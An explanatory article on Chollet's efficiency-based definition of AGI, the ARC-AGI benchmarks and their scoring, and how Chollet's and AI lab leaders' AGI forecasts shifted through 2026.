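# When AGI will arrive if intelligence means learning new skills efficiently

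## What Chollet means by intelligence and how ARC tests it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades, partly because people use the term in at least two senses. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, uses a different standard. He and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation to run his tests of machine intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

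The two definitions can give arrival dates for AGI that are years apart. A company could collect training data for accounting, then radiology, then contract law, until its software did most paid work better than people do. That software would meet OpenAI's definition, but not Chollet's if it needed a million worked cases to learn each new profession and a human trainee needed a few hundred. The Foundation expects something like this split. It wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy, but that current systems fall short of AGI because they reason well only where they have enough knowledge of a field and exact feedback on their answers.

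So when AGI in Chollet's sense will arrive depends on how fast machines are closing the gap with humans in learning efficiency. That gap is harder to measure than a gap in performance.

### Skill and intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) builds much of its case on chess. In the 1970s, many researchers thought a machine would need the full range of human reasoning to play chess at the top level. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through moves, and its builders learned almost nothing about human thought. We can fairly conclude that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it using abilities that are useful for other things too. We can't conclude the same about a machine whose makers built the skill into it.

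Programmers can make a system skilled at a task by writing in what they know about it, or by supplying practice data until the system has met nearly every situation it will face. Chollet calls this "buying" skill. He gives the example of a lookup table that finds the stored situation nearest to the current one and repeats the action recorded there. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game but would be useless at the next one. A real example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

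Chollet focuses on generalization, the ability to handle situations unlike those a system has met before, and he ranks it by degree. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every position shows none, because no position is new to it. Local generalization means handling new examples of a familiar kind, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs sorts new ones. Broad generalization covers a whole field of activity, including situations the makers did not foresee. A household robot that could enter any kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 the only examples were living things. AGI in Chollet's sense requires extreme generalization across the range of things people do, but he designed his first test to measure broad generalization.

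Chollet also requires the situation to be new to both the system and its developers, a condition that shaped all his tests. Otherwise, the developers may have done the thinking for the system.

### The formula

Chollet turns this into a measure of skill-acquisition efficiency. In simplified form:

Intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of w × S × G ÷ (P + E)

- *w* is the value we place on the task. For human-like intelligence, tasks that mean nothing to people get zero.
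- *S* is the skill the system reaches.
- *G* is generalization difficulty, between 0 and 1. It is the share of a good solution that one could not derive from the system's starting state together with the simplest program that did perfectly in practice. If that program already works in the real test, *G* is zero.
- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contained before it began.
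- *E* is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, measured against the size of the solution.

The full version also weights each possible course of practice by its probability, so a system that learns the task only some of the time scores lower.

In an invented example, programs A and B learn an unfamiliar card game, and both end up winning 80% of their test hands, so *S* is 0.8. For both, *w* is 1, *G* is 0.5 and *P* is 0.1. A practised on forty hands and B on forty thousand. *E* measures information rather than the number of hands, but Chollet adds it up step by step, so a lesson that a slow learner needs twice is counted twice. If *E* comes to 0.3 for A and 3.9 for B, A scores 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1 and B scores 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 3.9) = 0.1. A leaderboard would show a tie, but by Chollet's measure A is ten times as intelligent at this game. If A's programmers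 had written half the strategy into it beforehand, *P* would have been higher and *G* lower, and much of A's lead would have come from their work rather than its own learning.

Nobody can apply the formula directly to real systems, because Chollet defines *G*, *P* and *E* through the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result, and no general method exists for finding that length. He presents it as a guide for research and test design, and says that other definitions may be just as valid. For practical comparisons, he recommends choosing systems with similar priors and then counting experience.

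### The grid puzzles

Following that advice, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. The only prior knowledge it requires is what psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of notions that people seem to have from very early in life: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and that shapes have insides, outsides and symmetries. It requires no language or facts about the world.

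In each ARC task, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average, with each grid no larger than 30 by 30 cells. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, choosing the height and width of the answer and filling in every cell. An attempt fails if any cell is wrong. Chollet allowed three attempts, and the Foundation now allows two. Every task has its own rule, and some tasks stay private.

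ARC-AGI-1 is easy for clever people but only moderately easy for the average person. The first human tests were small. Three people with high IQs solved every task between them, and two early testers scored 97% and 98% on the private set. LeGris and Vong (2024), in *H-ARC*, later gave the 800 public tasks to 1,729 people, who averaged 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the evaluation set.

The original ARC could also be partly solved by brute force. Entrants in a 2020 contest together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by having computers try huge numbers of candidate programs. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) kept the format but introduced harder tasks that combine several rules. One task, e3721c99, shows coloured rectangles with holes in them and a set of other shapes, also with holes. The rectangles are a key to colouring the other shapes. If the blue rectangle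 has two holes, for example, every shape with two holes must turn blue. A solver has to pick out the objects, count their holes, and realise that the rectangles stand for an instruction. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the test, it reported that the AI systems of early 2025 missed that last step. They looked for symmetries and mirror images and never treated the rectangles as symbols.

For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation tested 407 members of the public in person. Their median time on solved tasks was a little over two minutes. Neither occupation nor experience with programming or mathematics clearly predicted who did well, which is decent evidence that the puzzles do not reward specialist training. The advertised human score of 100% means only that at least two people solved each task. Individual testers averaged 60%, according to ARC Prize's own launch table. In the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human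 baseline surpassed (updated)*, a critic called the leaderboard misleading and argued that the technical paper implies a figure of about 53%.

### The games

In 2019, Chollet complained that his own test was too closed. He wanted solvers to try things, get feedback and try again, and he wanted the score to reflect how much feedback they needed. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes close to that. It has 135 small video games, 25 of them public. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says they come with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours, has a handful of keys and can sometimes click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions do not help.

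In the public game ls20, the player has to work out the rules without instructions, starting with the fact that pressing keys moves an object around a map. The player must bring a symbol to a target, matching the target's shape, colour and rotation, before energy runs out. Touching certain places on the map changes the symbol. The second level adds refuelling stations that each work only once. The third has a spot that changes the symbol's colour, and on the fifth the spot that rotates the symbol moves about, so timing matters. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of its AI agent assumed the stations were reusable. The agent carried on for 42 moves after the game first contradicted its predictions, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

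The Foundation tested 486 people on 414 candidate games in San Francisco, paying them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished. No player saw the same game twice. A game could enter the test only if at least two of roughly ten players completed all its levels, and the Foundation again describes the test as 100% solvable by humans. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports much lower completion rates for individual players. Six of 13 people finished ls20, and two of 14 finished a game called bp35. Across the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and the private games are harder.

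The games may also call on more than core knowledge. The designers banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud as they played, and in 37 of 144 successful runs the players compared the game to something they knew from outside it. One mistook an object for a Mario-style teleport pipe and had to drop the idea. AI agents also made such comparisons, for example to peg solitaire, in 26 of 119 successful runs. These comparisons show that both people and AI agents bring outside knowledge to the games, but not that they need it.

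### How the scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 scores count actions. For each completed level, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this rule:

Level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², with a maximum of 1.15

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. If it takes 9, the squared ratio is 123%, but the score is capped at 115%. (The equation printed in the Foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow up to 132%, but the paper's text and the documentation both set the limit at 115%.) Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count more. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, needs twice the actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 1) ÷ 15, or about 47%. No game can score above the weighted share of levels completed,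 and the total score is the average over all games.

The human baseline has changed since the launch. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that it was the second-best of ten first-time players. The Foundation then changed it to the median player on each level and raised the cap from 100% to 115%, which ARC Prize also recorded in its software log. The Foundation explained that the old baseline let one lucky run set the standard. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point while AI systems were near zero, but it matters more for any claim that a system has passed human level, because the new baseline is easier to beat. The median also covers only the people who completed the level, which can be two or three players out of a dozen on the last level of a hard game, so the baseline player may be much better than the average person.

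### What the tests leave out

Chollet's formula divides skill by priors plus experience. ARC-AGI-3 measures only the part of that experience a system gains inside the game. It doesn't count thinking between moves, however long that takes. Since 2025 the Foundation has also published the dollar cost of each run, which covers computing at test time. Neither measure includes the data used to train the system.

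That omission is substantial for a large language model (LLM), a network trained to predict text and the basis of today's leading AI systems. Everything an LLM learned in training is part of its starting state, and whatever is relevant to the games belongs under *P*. This can distort results, because developers can have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successes, millions of times over. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation says it believes this happened with the first two tests, on purpose or by accident. It cites modest but telling evidence. When Google's Gemini 3 was given grids of numbers with no mention of ARC, its reasoning referred to the numbers by the colours that ARC assigns to them. The Foundation therefore made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones, and its official leaderboard is meant for systems that haven't been specially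 prepared for the test.

Those measures guard against training for the test. They do not adjust for a model's general knowledge, and it is hard to say how large that adjustment should be. Chollet's *P* counts only knowledge that helps with the task, so most of what an LLM has read would count little against it in a game like ls20, while anything it learned about puzzles, maps and video games would count more. The human testers had also learned about such things over decades, and nobody has measured how much of this knowledge they or the models had. In 2019 Chollet took the stricter position that a test founded on core knowledge should not be used at all to compare people with AI systems that start out knowing more.

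## How Chollet's AGI forecast has changed since 2019

Chollet once thought AGI was about ten years away. In 2025 he cut that to about five years, and in March 2026 he predicted it for 2030 or the early 2030s. He reportedly brought the date forward again in September 2026, but the reports don't specify a year. Throughout, he kept much the same definition of AGI but changed his view of how close existing methods are to meeting it.

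In 2019 Chollet gave no date for AGI. Neural networks could solve almost none of the ARC puzzles then, and that hardly changed over the next five years, while LLMs became far larger and far better at almost everything else. Chollet took this as evidence that the field was building more skilled systems without getting much closer to intelligence.

### The 2024 debate with Dwarkesh Patel

In June 2024 Chollet and Knoop went on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* to announce a prize of more than $1 million for solving ARC-AGI-1. They spent much of the episode arguing with its host, Dwarkesh Patel, about whether LLMs could lead to AGI.

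Chollet held that an LLM stores a huge number of small, program-like templates taken from its training text. When a user asks a question, the model retrieves a template that fits and fills in the details. This works well for questions like those in the training text but fails when no stored template fits, because the model can't put together a new procedure on the spot. A bigger model holds more templates and so gets better exam results, but it is no better at handling unfamiliar problems.

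Patel replied that generalization may just be combining enough templates flexibly. People also solve new problems by reusing parts of old solutions. If a model can combine its templates in enough ways, it is hard to say what a person does that the model doesn't.

If Patel was right, ARC scores should rise as models grow, and if Chollet was right, they should stay low until someone changes the method. According to the forum post *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast*, Patel asked three times why the best LLM wouldn't saturate the test within a year, meaning score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between leading systems. Chollet said that only experiment could settle the matter, but he doubted that scaling up LLMs would saturate it and thought existing methods had reached a plateau. Knoop said he had once shared Patel's expectation, but argued that the plateau became more plausible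 the longer ARC remained unsaturated.

Patel also asked whether a model that scored about 80% on ARC would be AGI. Chollet said it quite possibly would, as long as nobody had trained it on material meant to anticipate the test, such as huge numbers of generated practice puzzles. Outsiders can rarely check that condition, because AI companies seldom publish their training data. OpenAI's o3 passed 80% six months later, after training that included public ARC puzzles.

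In the same conversation, Chollet said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Afifi-Sabet (2026) revisited the remark more than two years later in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Chollet's reasons were that OpenAI had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that excitement about LLMs had drawn people and money away from other ideas. Nobody can check how fast the field would have moved otherwise, but his estimate looks high in hindsight, since he halved his own forecast about a year later, in large part because of OpenAI's reasoning models.

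### Greenblatt's attempt with GPT-4o

Within days of the podcast, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested how well an ordinary LLM could do on ARC. He used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, which solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles when answering directly. Greenblatt asked it to reason about each puzzle and write a Python program that applied the puzzle's rule. He repeated this until he had about 8,000 programs per puzzle, including corrected versions of the most promising ones. He then ran the programs on the example grids and used the results to choose which answers to submit.

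His method solved about 50% of a set of public puzzles. At the time, the best result on the private puzzles was 34%. ARC Prize later ran his method on puzzles that were not public, and it solved a little over 40%.

Patel and Chollet could each cite the result in support of their view. It gave Patel's view some support because GPT-4o had written correct programs for puzzles it had probably never seen, which is hard to explain if it could only repeat stored procedures. But the model needed thousands of attempts and an outside program to check them, while a person solving the same puzzle considers a handful of ideas. Chollet answered that generating many programs, running them and keeping the ones that work is program synthesis, the approach he had been recommending.

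### The route Chollet favours

Program synthesis means searching for a short program that fits the examples. For an ARC puzzle, the program might be "find the largest shape, mirror it and colour it red". A computer can run such a program on the example grids and quickly check whether it reproduces them. Program synthesis can find an exact rule from two or three examples, while a neural network trained from scratch may need thousands.

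The difficulty is the number of possible programs. Suppose a language for describing grid puzzles has 50 basic operations and the rule takes six steps. There are 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, programs of that length. If a neural network can use the puzzle to narrow each step to three likely operations, only 3⁶, or 729, remain. The network picks out operations worth trying, much as a chess player intuits which moves are worth considering, and the search does the exact checking that neural networks do badly. Chollet would add a growing library of useful pieces from earlier solutions, so that the system can reuse them and learn faster as it goes.

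In January 2025 Chollet and Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to develop this approach, so their interest in it is now commercial as well as scientific.

Chollet's forecast therefore doesn't depend on LLMs alone. An LLM can guide the search, as GPT-4o did for Greenblatt, but another network could do so if LLMs stopped improving. LLMs may also learn to do the whole job themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact notation for each game's rules and used it to plan its moves. This fits Chollet's belief that solving new problems takes something like a program, but it is some evidence against his doubts that LLMs could do this.

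### From ten years to five

In August 2025 Chollet said his estimate of the time to AGI had gone from "ten years-ish" to "five-ish". Larger models had little to do with the change. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his argument that models as large as GPT-4.5 scored only about 10% on ARC, while people scored more than 95%. The human figure describes clever test-takers, so it overstates average performance, but the gap was large either way.

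Chollet changed his mind because of test-time adaptation, a group of methods that let a model search, reason or retrain itself while it works on a new problem. In one method, the software turns the three example pairs in an ARC puzzle into hundreds by rotating the grids and swapping the colours, then briefly trains a copy of the model on them before generating an answer. In another, which o3 and later "reasoning" models use, the model writes out a long chain of thought, tries ideas and drops the ones that fail. In 2024 Chollet had complained that LLMs were frozen after training and could only retrieve what they had stored. Test-time adaptation addresses much of that complaint because it lets a model change its approach to suit each problem.

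Chollet did not soften his view of scaling. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of a talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Chollet (2025) wrote that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization".

The 2025 ARC Prize contest offers some support for his emphasis on adaptation, since the top three teams all built on test-time training and on combining several models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, says the winning team scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. That team also relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles, so part of its score came from practice beforehand, which should count for less under Chollet's own formula.

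### The 2026 forecasts

In March 2026, as the Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said he expected AGI in 2030 or the early 2030s, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or ARC-AGI-7. This was hardly a change, since his August 2025 forecast of five years also pointed to 2030. The Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. At that pace, ARC-AGI-6 would come out in 2029 and ARC-AGI-7 in 2030, which fits his forecast. Chollet seems to have expected the Foundation to find three or four more gaps between people and AI, and developers to close each one in about a year.

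Developers then made much faster progress on ARC-AGI-3. In February 2026, Chollet predicted that frontier models would saturate it in "about one year". In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score in one of the Foundation's two test set-ups. In a post quoted on Hacker News, Chollet wrote that this had happened "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that the speed of progress would surprise many people.

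Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese summary of a report by The Decoder, reports that Chollet also brought his AGI forecast forward. It gives no new date, and neither does Chollet's post as quoted in the discussion. The "2x" remark was about how long ARC-AGI-3 would last, but the summary places it right beside the news about his forecast, so readers could easily think he had halved the time to AGI.

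Chollet's remark doesn't justify halving the remaining time, which would bring AGI to about 2028. In February he predicted that scores on ARC-AGI-3 would "go up fast" if the big laboratories worked directly on the test, as he said they had done with ARC-AGI-2. Quick success could therefore come from faster progress in general, a lot of effort aimed at one test, or both. His AGI forecast also covers abilities that no ARC test has measured yet, and the speed at which developers solved a known type of game is weak evidence about those. Still, someone who expected AGI after three or four more gaps of about a year each has good reason to expect it sooner when one of them lasts only six months. A date somewhat before 2030 would fit what Chollet has said, but he has not committed to one in the statements quoted in these reports.

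### Mike Knoop and the search for new ideas

Knoop has said less about when AGI will arrive than about the obstacles to it. "We are idea-constrained for AGI", he said in a 2025 ARC Prize statement welcoming the US government's support for open-source AI. He thinks openness produces more ideas by bringing more people to the problem. The Foundation applies this idea in its contests, and the 2026 edition offers more than $2 million in prizes for solutions that entrants share publicly. The Foundation still claims on its front page that "scaling alone will not produce general intelligence".

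The claim has held up well if "scaling" means training ever larger models on ever more text. GPT-4.5's low score on ARC-AGI-1 supports it, as does the jump in scores that came with reasoning models. But the claim would be hard to disprove, because anyone can call a successful method a new idea afterwards. When o3 arrived, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he was no longer sure it counted as an LLM. If it does, Patel was largely right in 2024 to expect that LLMs would soon solve ARC-AGI-1; otherwise, Chollet was right that solving it would take something else.

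TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) also reports Knoop's argument that ARC results give early warning of economic change. His evidence is that ARC-AGI-1 went unbeaten for five years until reasoning models appeared, and that ARC-AGI-2 was beaten about a year later, as models released in November and December 2025 became able to carry out long programming jobs. On this view, success on ARC-AGI-3 should show that AI agents are about to become useful in unfamiliar settings. The argument rests on only two cases, and in the second the test was beaten at about the same time as the useful ability arrived, so the result gave little advance warning. The prediction for ARC-AGI-3 can still be checked, because if Knoop is right, agents should get noticeably better at unfamiliar work during 2027.

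He has been cautious about the AGI label. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the start of an AGI era, partly because of its ARC-AGI-3 score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes Knoop's response that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

### When the Foundation would say AGI has arrived

In his December 2024 post about o3, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This rule has an advantage over any fixed exam because developers can't train for a test that nobody has written yet. The rule also follows from his definition of AGI, since no such task should exist for a system that meets that definition.

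The rule is hard to apply because test designers who fail to find such a task may have run out of ideas rather than shown that none exists. They have already been wrong once about where AI would fall short. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, they expected AI systems to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games the systems could finish. ARC Prize now reports that frontier models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have understood the rules.

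An AI system could also pass every test the Foundation was able to build and still fall short of the definition, because a good test item has to be short, cheap and easy for a computer to mark. The Foundation's human testers played for 90 minutes at a time, but many skills take people months to learn, such as how to run a shop or look after a difficult patient. Longer tasks might still separate people from AI even if designers could no longer find a 90-minute task that did.

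What counts as "easy" also matters, since the Foundation's testers already failed to finish most of their attempts at the public ARC-AGI-3 games. If designers can stump AI only with tasks that most people also fail, the rule is close to being met, whether or not the Foundation announces it.

Some critics think the Foundation has moved the goalposts. They point out that Chollet's 2019 paper presented ARC as a measure of "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The 2024 prize announcement described a solution as "on the critical path towards AGI". When AI systems solved ARC-AGI-1, the Foundation released a second test and then a third.

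In a January 2025 social media post, Chollet answered that ARC-AGI-1 was the simplest test of fluid intelligence he could design. A system that failed it could hardly adapt at all. Passing showed that a system had some fluid intelligence but gave little indication of how close it was to a person.

Most of the record supports him. In the 2019 paper, he designed the test to measure broad generalization and set a higher bar for AGI. In his post about o3, which Willison quoted at the time, he wrote that passing ARC-AGI "does not equate to achieving AGI" and predicted that o3 might score below 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2. The Foundation gave a similar warning when it launched ARC-AGI-3, months before any model came close to solving it.

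His answer to Patel in June 2024 is harder to reconcile with this. Even with his condition about training data, saying that an 80% score would "quite possibly" mean AGI is a much stronger claim than saying it would show "more than zero fluid intelligence". The critics are right that he came to think a pass on ARC-AGI-1 would prove less, although he did not change what he meant by AGI.

The next test, ARC-AGI-4, will show how close the stopping rule is to being met. The Foundation was already recruiting an engineer to lead work on it in April 2026, according to OnPageNews' *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark* (2026). In September, Chollet said it would come out in the first quarter of 2027, according to Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That month the Foundation said it was exploring how its next generation of benchmarks could test recursive self-improvement,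 in which an AI system makes itself better at making improvements, and open-ended innovation. It did not commit to testing either in ARC-AGI-4. Such tests would differ from puzzles that a member of the public can solve in a few minutes. Few people could design a better learning algorithm or invent something new on request, so an AI system that failed might be failing at something most people can't do either.

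## Who expects AGI sooner and who expects it later

Most heads of the big AI laboratories expect AGI before 2030, the date Chollet gave in March 2026, and one thinks his company already has it. Their best-known critics think current systems still learn too poorly. The two groups disagree partly about definitions and partly about how much further today's training methods can go.

### The laboratory leaders' dates

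Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

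He was vague about where that threshold lies. When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report that the technology writer Siegler quotes. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) sets the launch claim beside the more exact definition in OpenAI's charter, under which Astra would have to do most paid work better than people. OpenAI's examples included tasks within jobs, such as formatting a legal contract and drafting a tax return from a wage statement, but nobody has shown Astra doing most jobs from start to finish.

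Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said AGI is near without naming a year. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* (龙) reports that on a podcast in mid-2026 he called it very close and said GPT-5.6 was almost at the threshold. Shortly before the Astra launch he reportedly dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", though the quotation comes from a personal blog post, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026). His firmest dates, from October 2025, are for narrower goals than AGI. He wanted OpenAI to build an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

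Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and talks about "powerful AI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he was about 90% sure such a system would arrive within ten years. His hunch was one to three years, or between early 2027 and early 2029. His definition lists what the system can do and does not require it to have learned efficiently.

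Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In October 2026 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was two to three years away. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) traces his earlier forecasts. In April he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years and named computing power as the main bottleneck. In June he said three to five years, give or take one. His forecast therefore moved from roughly 2029–2031 to 2028–2029 between June and October.

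The article links the latest change partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also leads. Isomorphic says its system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's earlier model, at predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins in the hardest cases. That skill is impressive but specialised, so it is weak evidence of how fast a general system could learn a new one.

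Of the four, Hassabis has been the most explicit that current AI lacks something AGI needs. At Davos in January 2026 he thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and he listed learning from a few examples, continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after release), long-term memory and better planning. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) also notes that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. His shorter forecast therefore depends on researchers solving these problems soon.

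He has also proposed an "Einstein test". *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports a version in which developers would train an AI only on what people knew before 1901 and see whether it could produce Einstein's 1905 papers. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) gives a version in which the AI would have knowledge up to 1910 and would have to produce general relativity. Passing either version would be strong evidence of original thought. But almost every physicist alive in 1901 would have failed, so a machine could learn as well as most people do and still not pass.

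### Pretraining and evolution

A child hears perhaps 100 million words by her early teens. A large model trains on 10 trillion or more, about 100,000 times as many. If AGI means learning as efficiently as a person, this gap looks like a serious problem for anyone who expects it within three years.

Amodei accepts that models need far more data than people do, but he thinks the comparison is unfair. A model starts from random numbers, while a baby's brain already has much of the structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. He places pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, somewhere between evolution and a person's lifetime of learning. On this view, a model needs the trillions of words only once, and we should judge it by how quickly it learns afterwards.

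Defending pretraining as a model's equivalent of evolution helps less than it might seem under Chollet's formula. The defence counts pretraining as priors instead of experience, but relevant priors also lower the score, for people as well as models.

Another difficulty is that the genome is too small to hold anything like a library of facts. Human DNA has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most six billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. The weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. Most of what we inherit from evolution must therefore be a body, some drives and a good way of learning. The critics think the models lack a good way of learning.

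Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, made a related argument on Patel's podcast in November 2025. People learn mathematics and programming from much less practice than models need, and more reliably. Evolution might well explain why people are so good at seeing and walking, which our ancestors did for millions of years, but mathematics and programming are far too recent for it to have prepared us specifically for them. Sutskever took this as a sign that people have a better learning method.

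In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever said that models generalize far worse than people do, and estimated that a system able to learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. He said this before the 2026 model releases. The early end of his range is close to Chollet's date.

### Learning on the job

Patel has changed his view since he argued with Chollet in 2024. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he wrote that the main obstacle was the lack of continual learning. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to help with jobs such as editing his podcast transcripts. They did passably on the first day but were no better months later. A human assistant would have learned what he liked from the edits he rejected.

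He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. The first one tries to play and fails. The teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having played before. No notes would be good enough, because learning the saxophone takes practice.

Brockman's position is almost the reverse. Stratechery asked him whether AGI required a model that keeps learning, or whether writing things down was enough. He said that whether memories were stored in the model's weights or in a scratchpad was a detail, and that scratchpads had gone "unreasonably far". Chollet's formula gives him some support, since it doesn't depend on where a system stores what it has learned. ARC Prize found that Astra selected which strategy notes to carry forward as it played ARC-AGI-3, including rules it had worked out and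 unfinished plans. But the rules of those games fit on about a page, and it is much less clear that notes could hold what a nurse learns in her first year on a ward.

Altman has sounded closer to Patel on this point. In December 2025 he said that models could not yet identify something they were bad at and learn to do it by the next day. He pointed out that toddlers can, and he thought this ability was an important part of what OpenAI still had to build.

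Amodei thinks that learning within a long context may be enough. The context is the text a model can take into account at once, and the model can learn a style or a set of rules from it without changing its weights. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person some 50 hours to read. That is enough for a decent introduction to a new job, but an employee who has been there six months has had about a thousand hours, much of it spent making mistakes and being corrected. Amodei regards longer contexts as mostly an engineering problem, and he also expects progress on continual learning.

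His other argument is that reinforcement learning should produce models that generalize better as laboratories extend it from mathematics problems to coding and then to a wide variety of other work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. He compares it to the early history of language models, when models trained on a narrow range of text generalized badly and training on much broader text fixed the problem.

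Patel drew the opposite conclusion in December 2025. Laboratories were paying for practice environments that taught models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that there would be little reason to build in those skills beforehand if models were about to learn on the job as people do. An employer doesn't need a training programme for every task in a new employee's job. Amodei can answer that the environments are meant to provide variety, and that no single skill matters much. To settle this, researchers would have to test models on work unlike anything in their training, which is hard for outsiders because laboratories keep most of their training environments secret.

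Sutskever uses an example of two students to explain why broad practice might still disappoint. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes superb. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because he needed so little practice to get good. Sutskever thinks models are like an extreme version of the first student, since developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. This would explain how a model can win programming contests but alternate between the same two bugs in ordinary software.

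Brockman offers a small piece of evidence on the other side. Over the past year, OpenAI's staff had written detailed instructions, called skills, to show the models how the company does things. He told Stratechery that several of these now make Astra perform worse because it finds better approaches by itself. This is an anecdote from someone selling the model, but it is what we would expect if models were coming to need less built-in help.

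In June 2025 Patel thought there was an even chance that by 2028 an AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing up receipts. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In the December update he expected laboratories to announce some form of continual learning in 2026 but thought matching human learning might take another five to ten years.

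### Learning from the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found the start-up AMI Labs, thinks AI labs are training on the wrong kind of data. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Companies have recorded millions of hours of driving, but their cars still can't go everywhere a new driver can. LeCun says this is because the teenager already has a world model, an internal sense of how things move and what will happen if she turns the wheel. She built it over years of watching and touching things.

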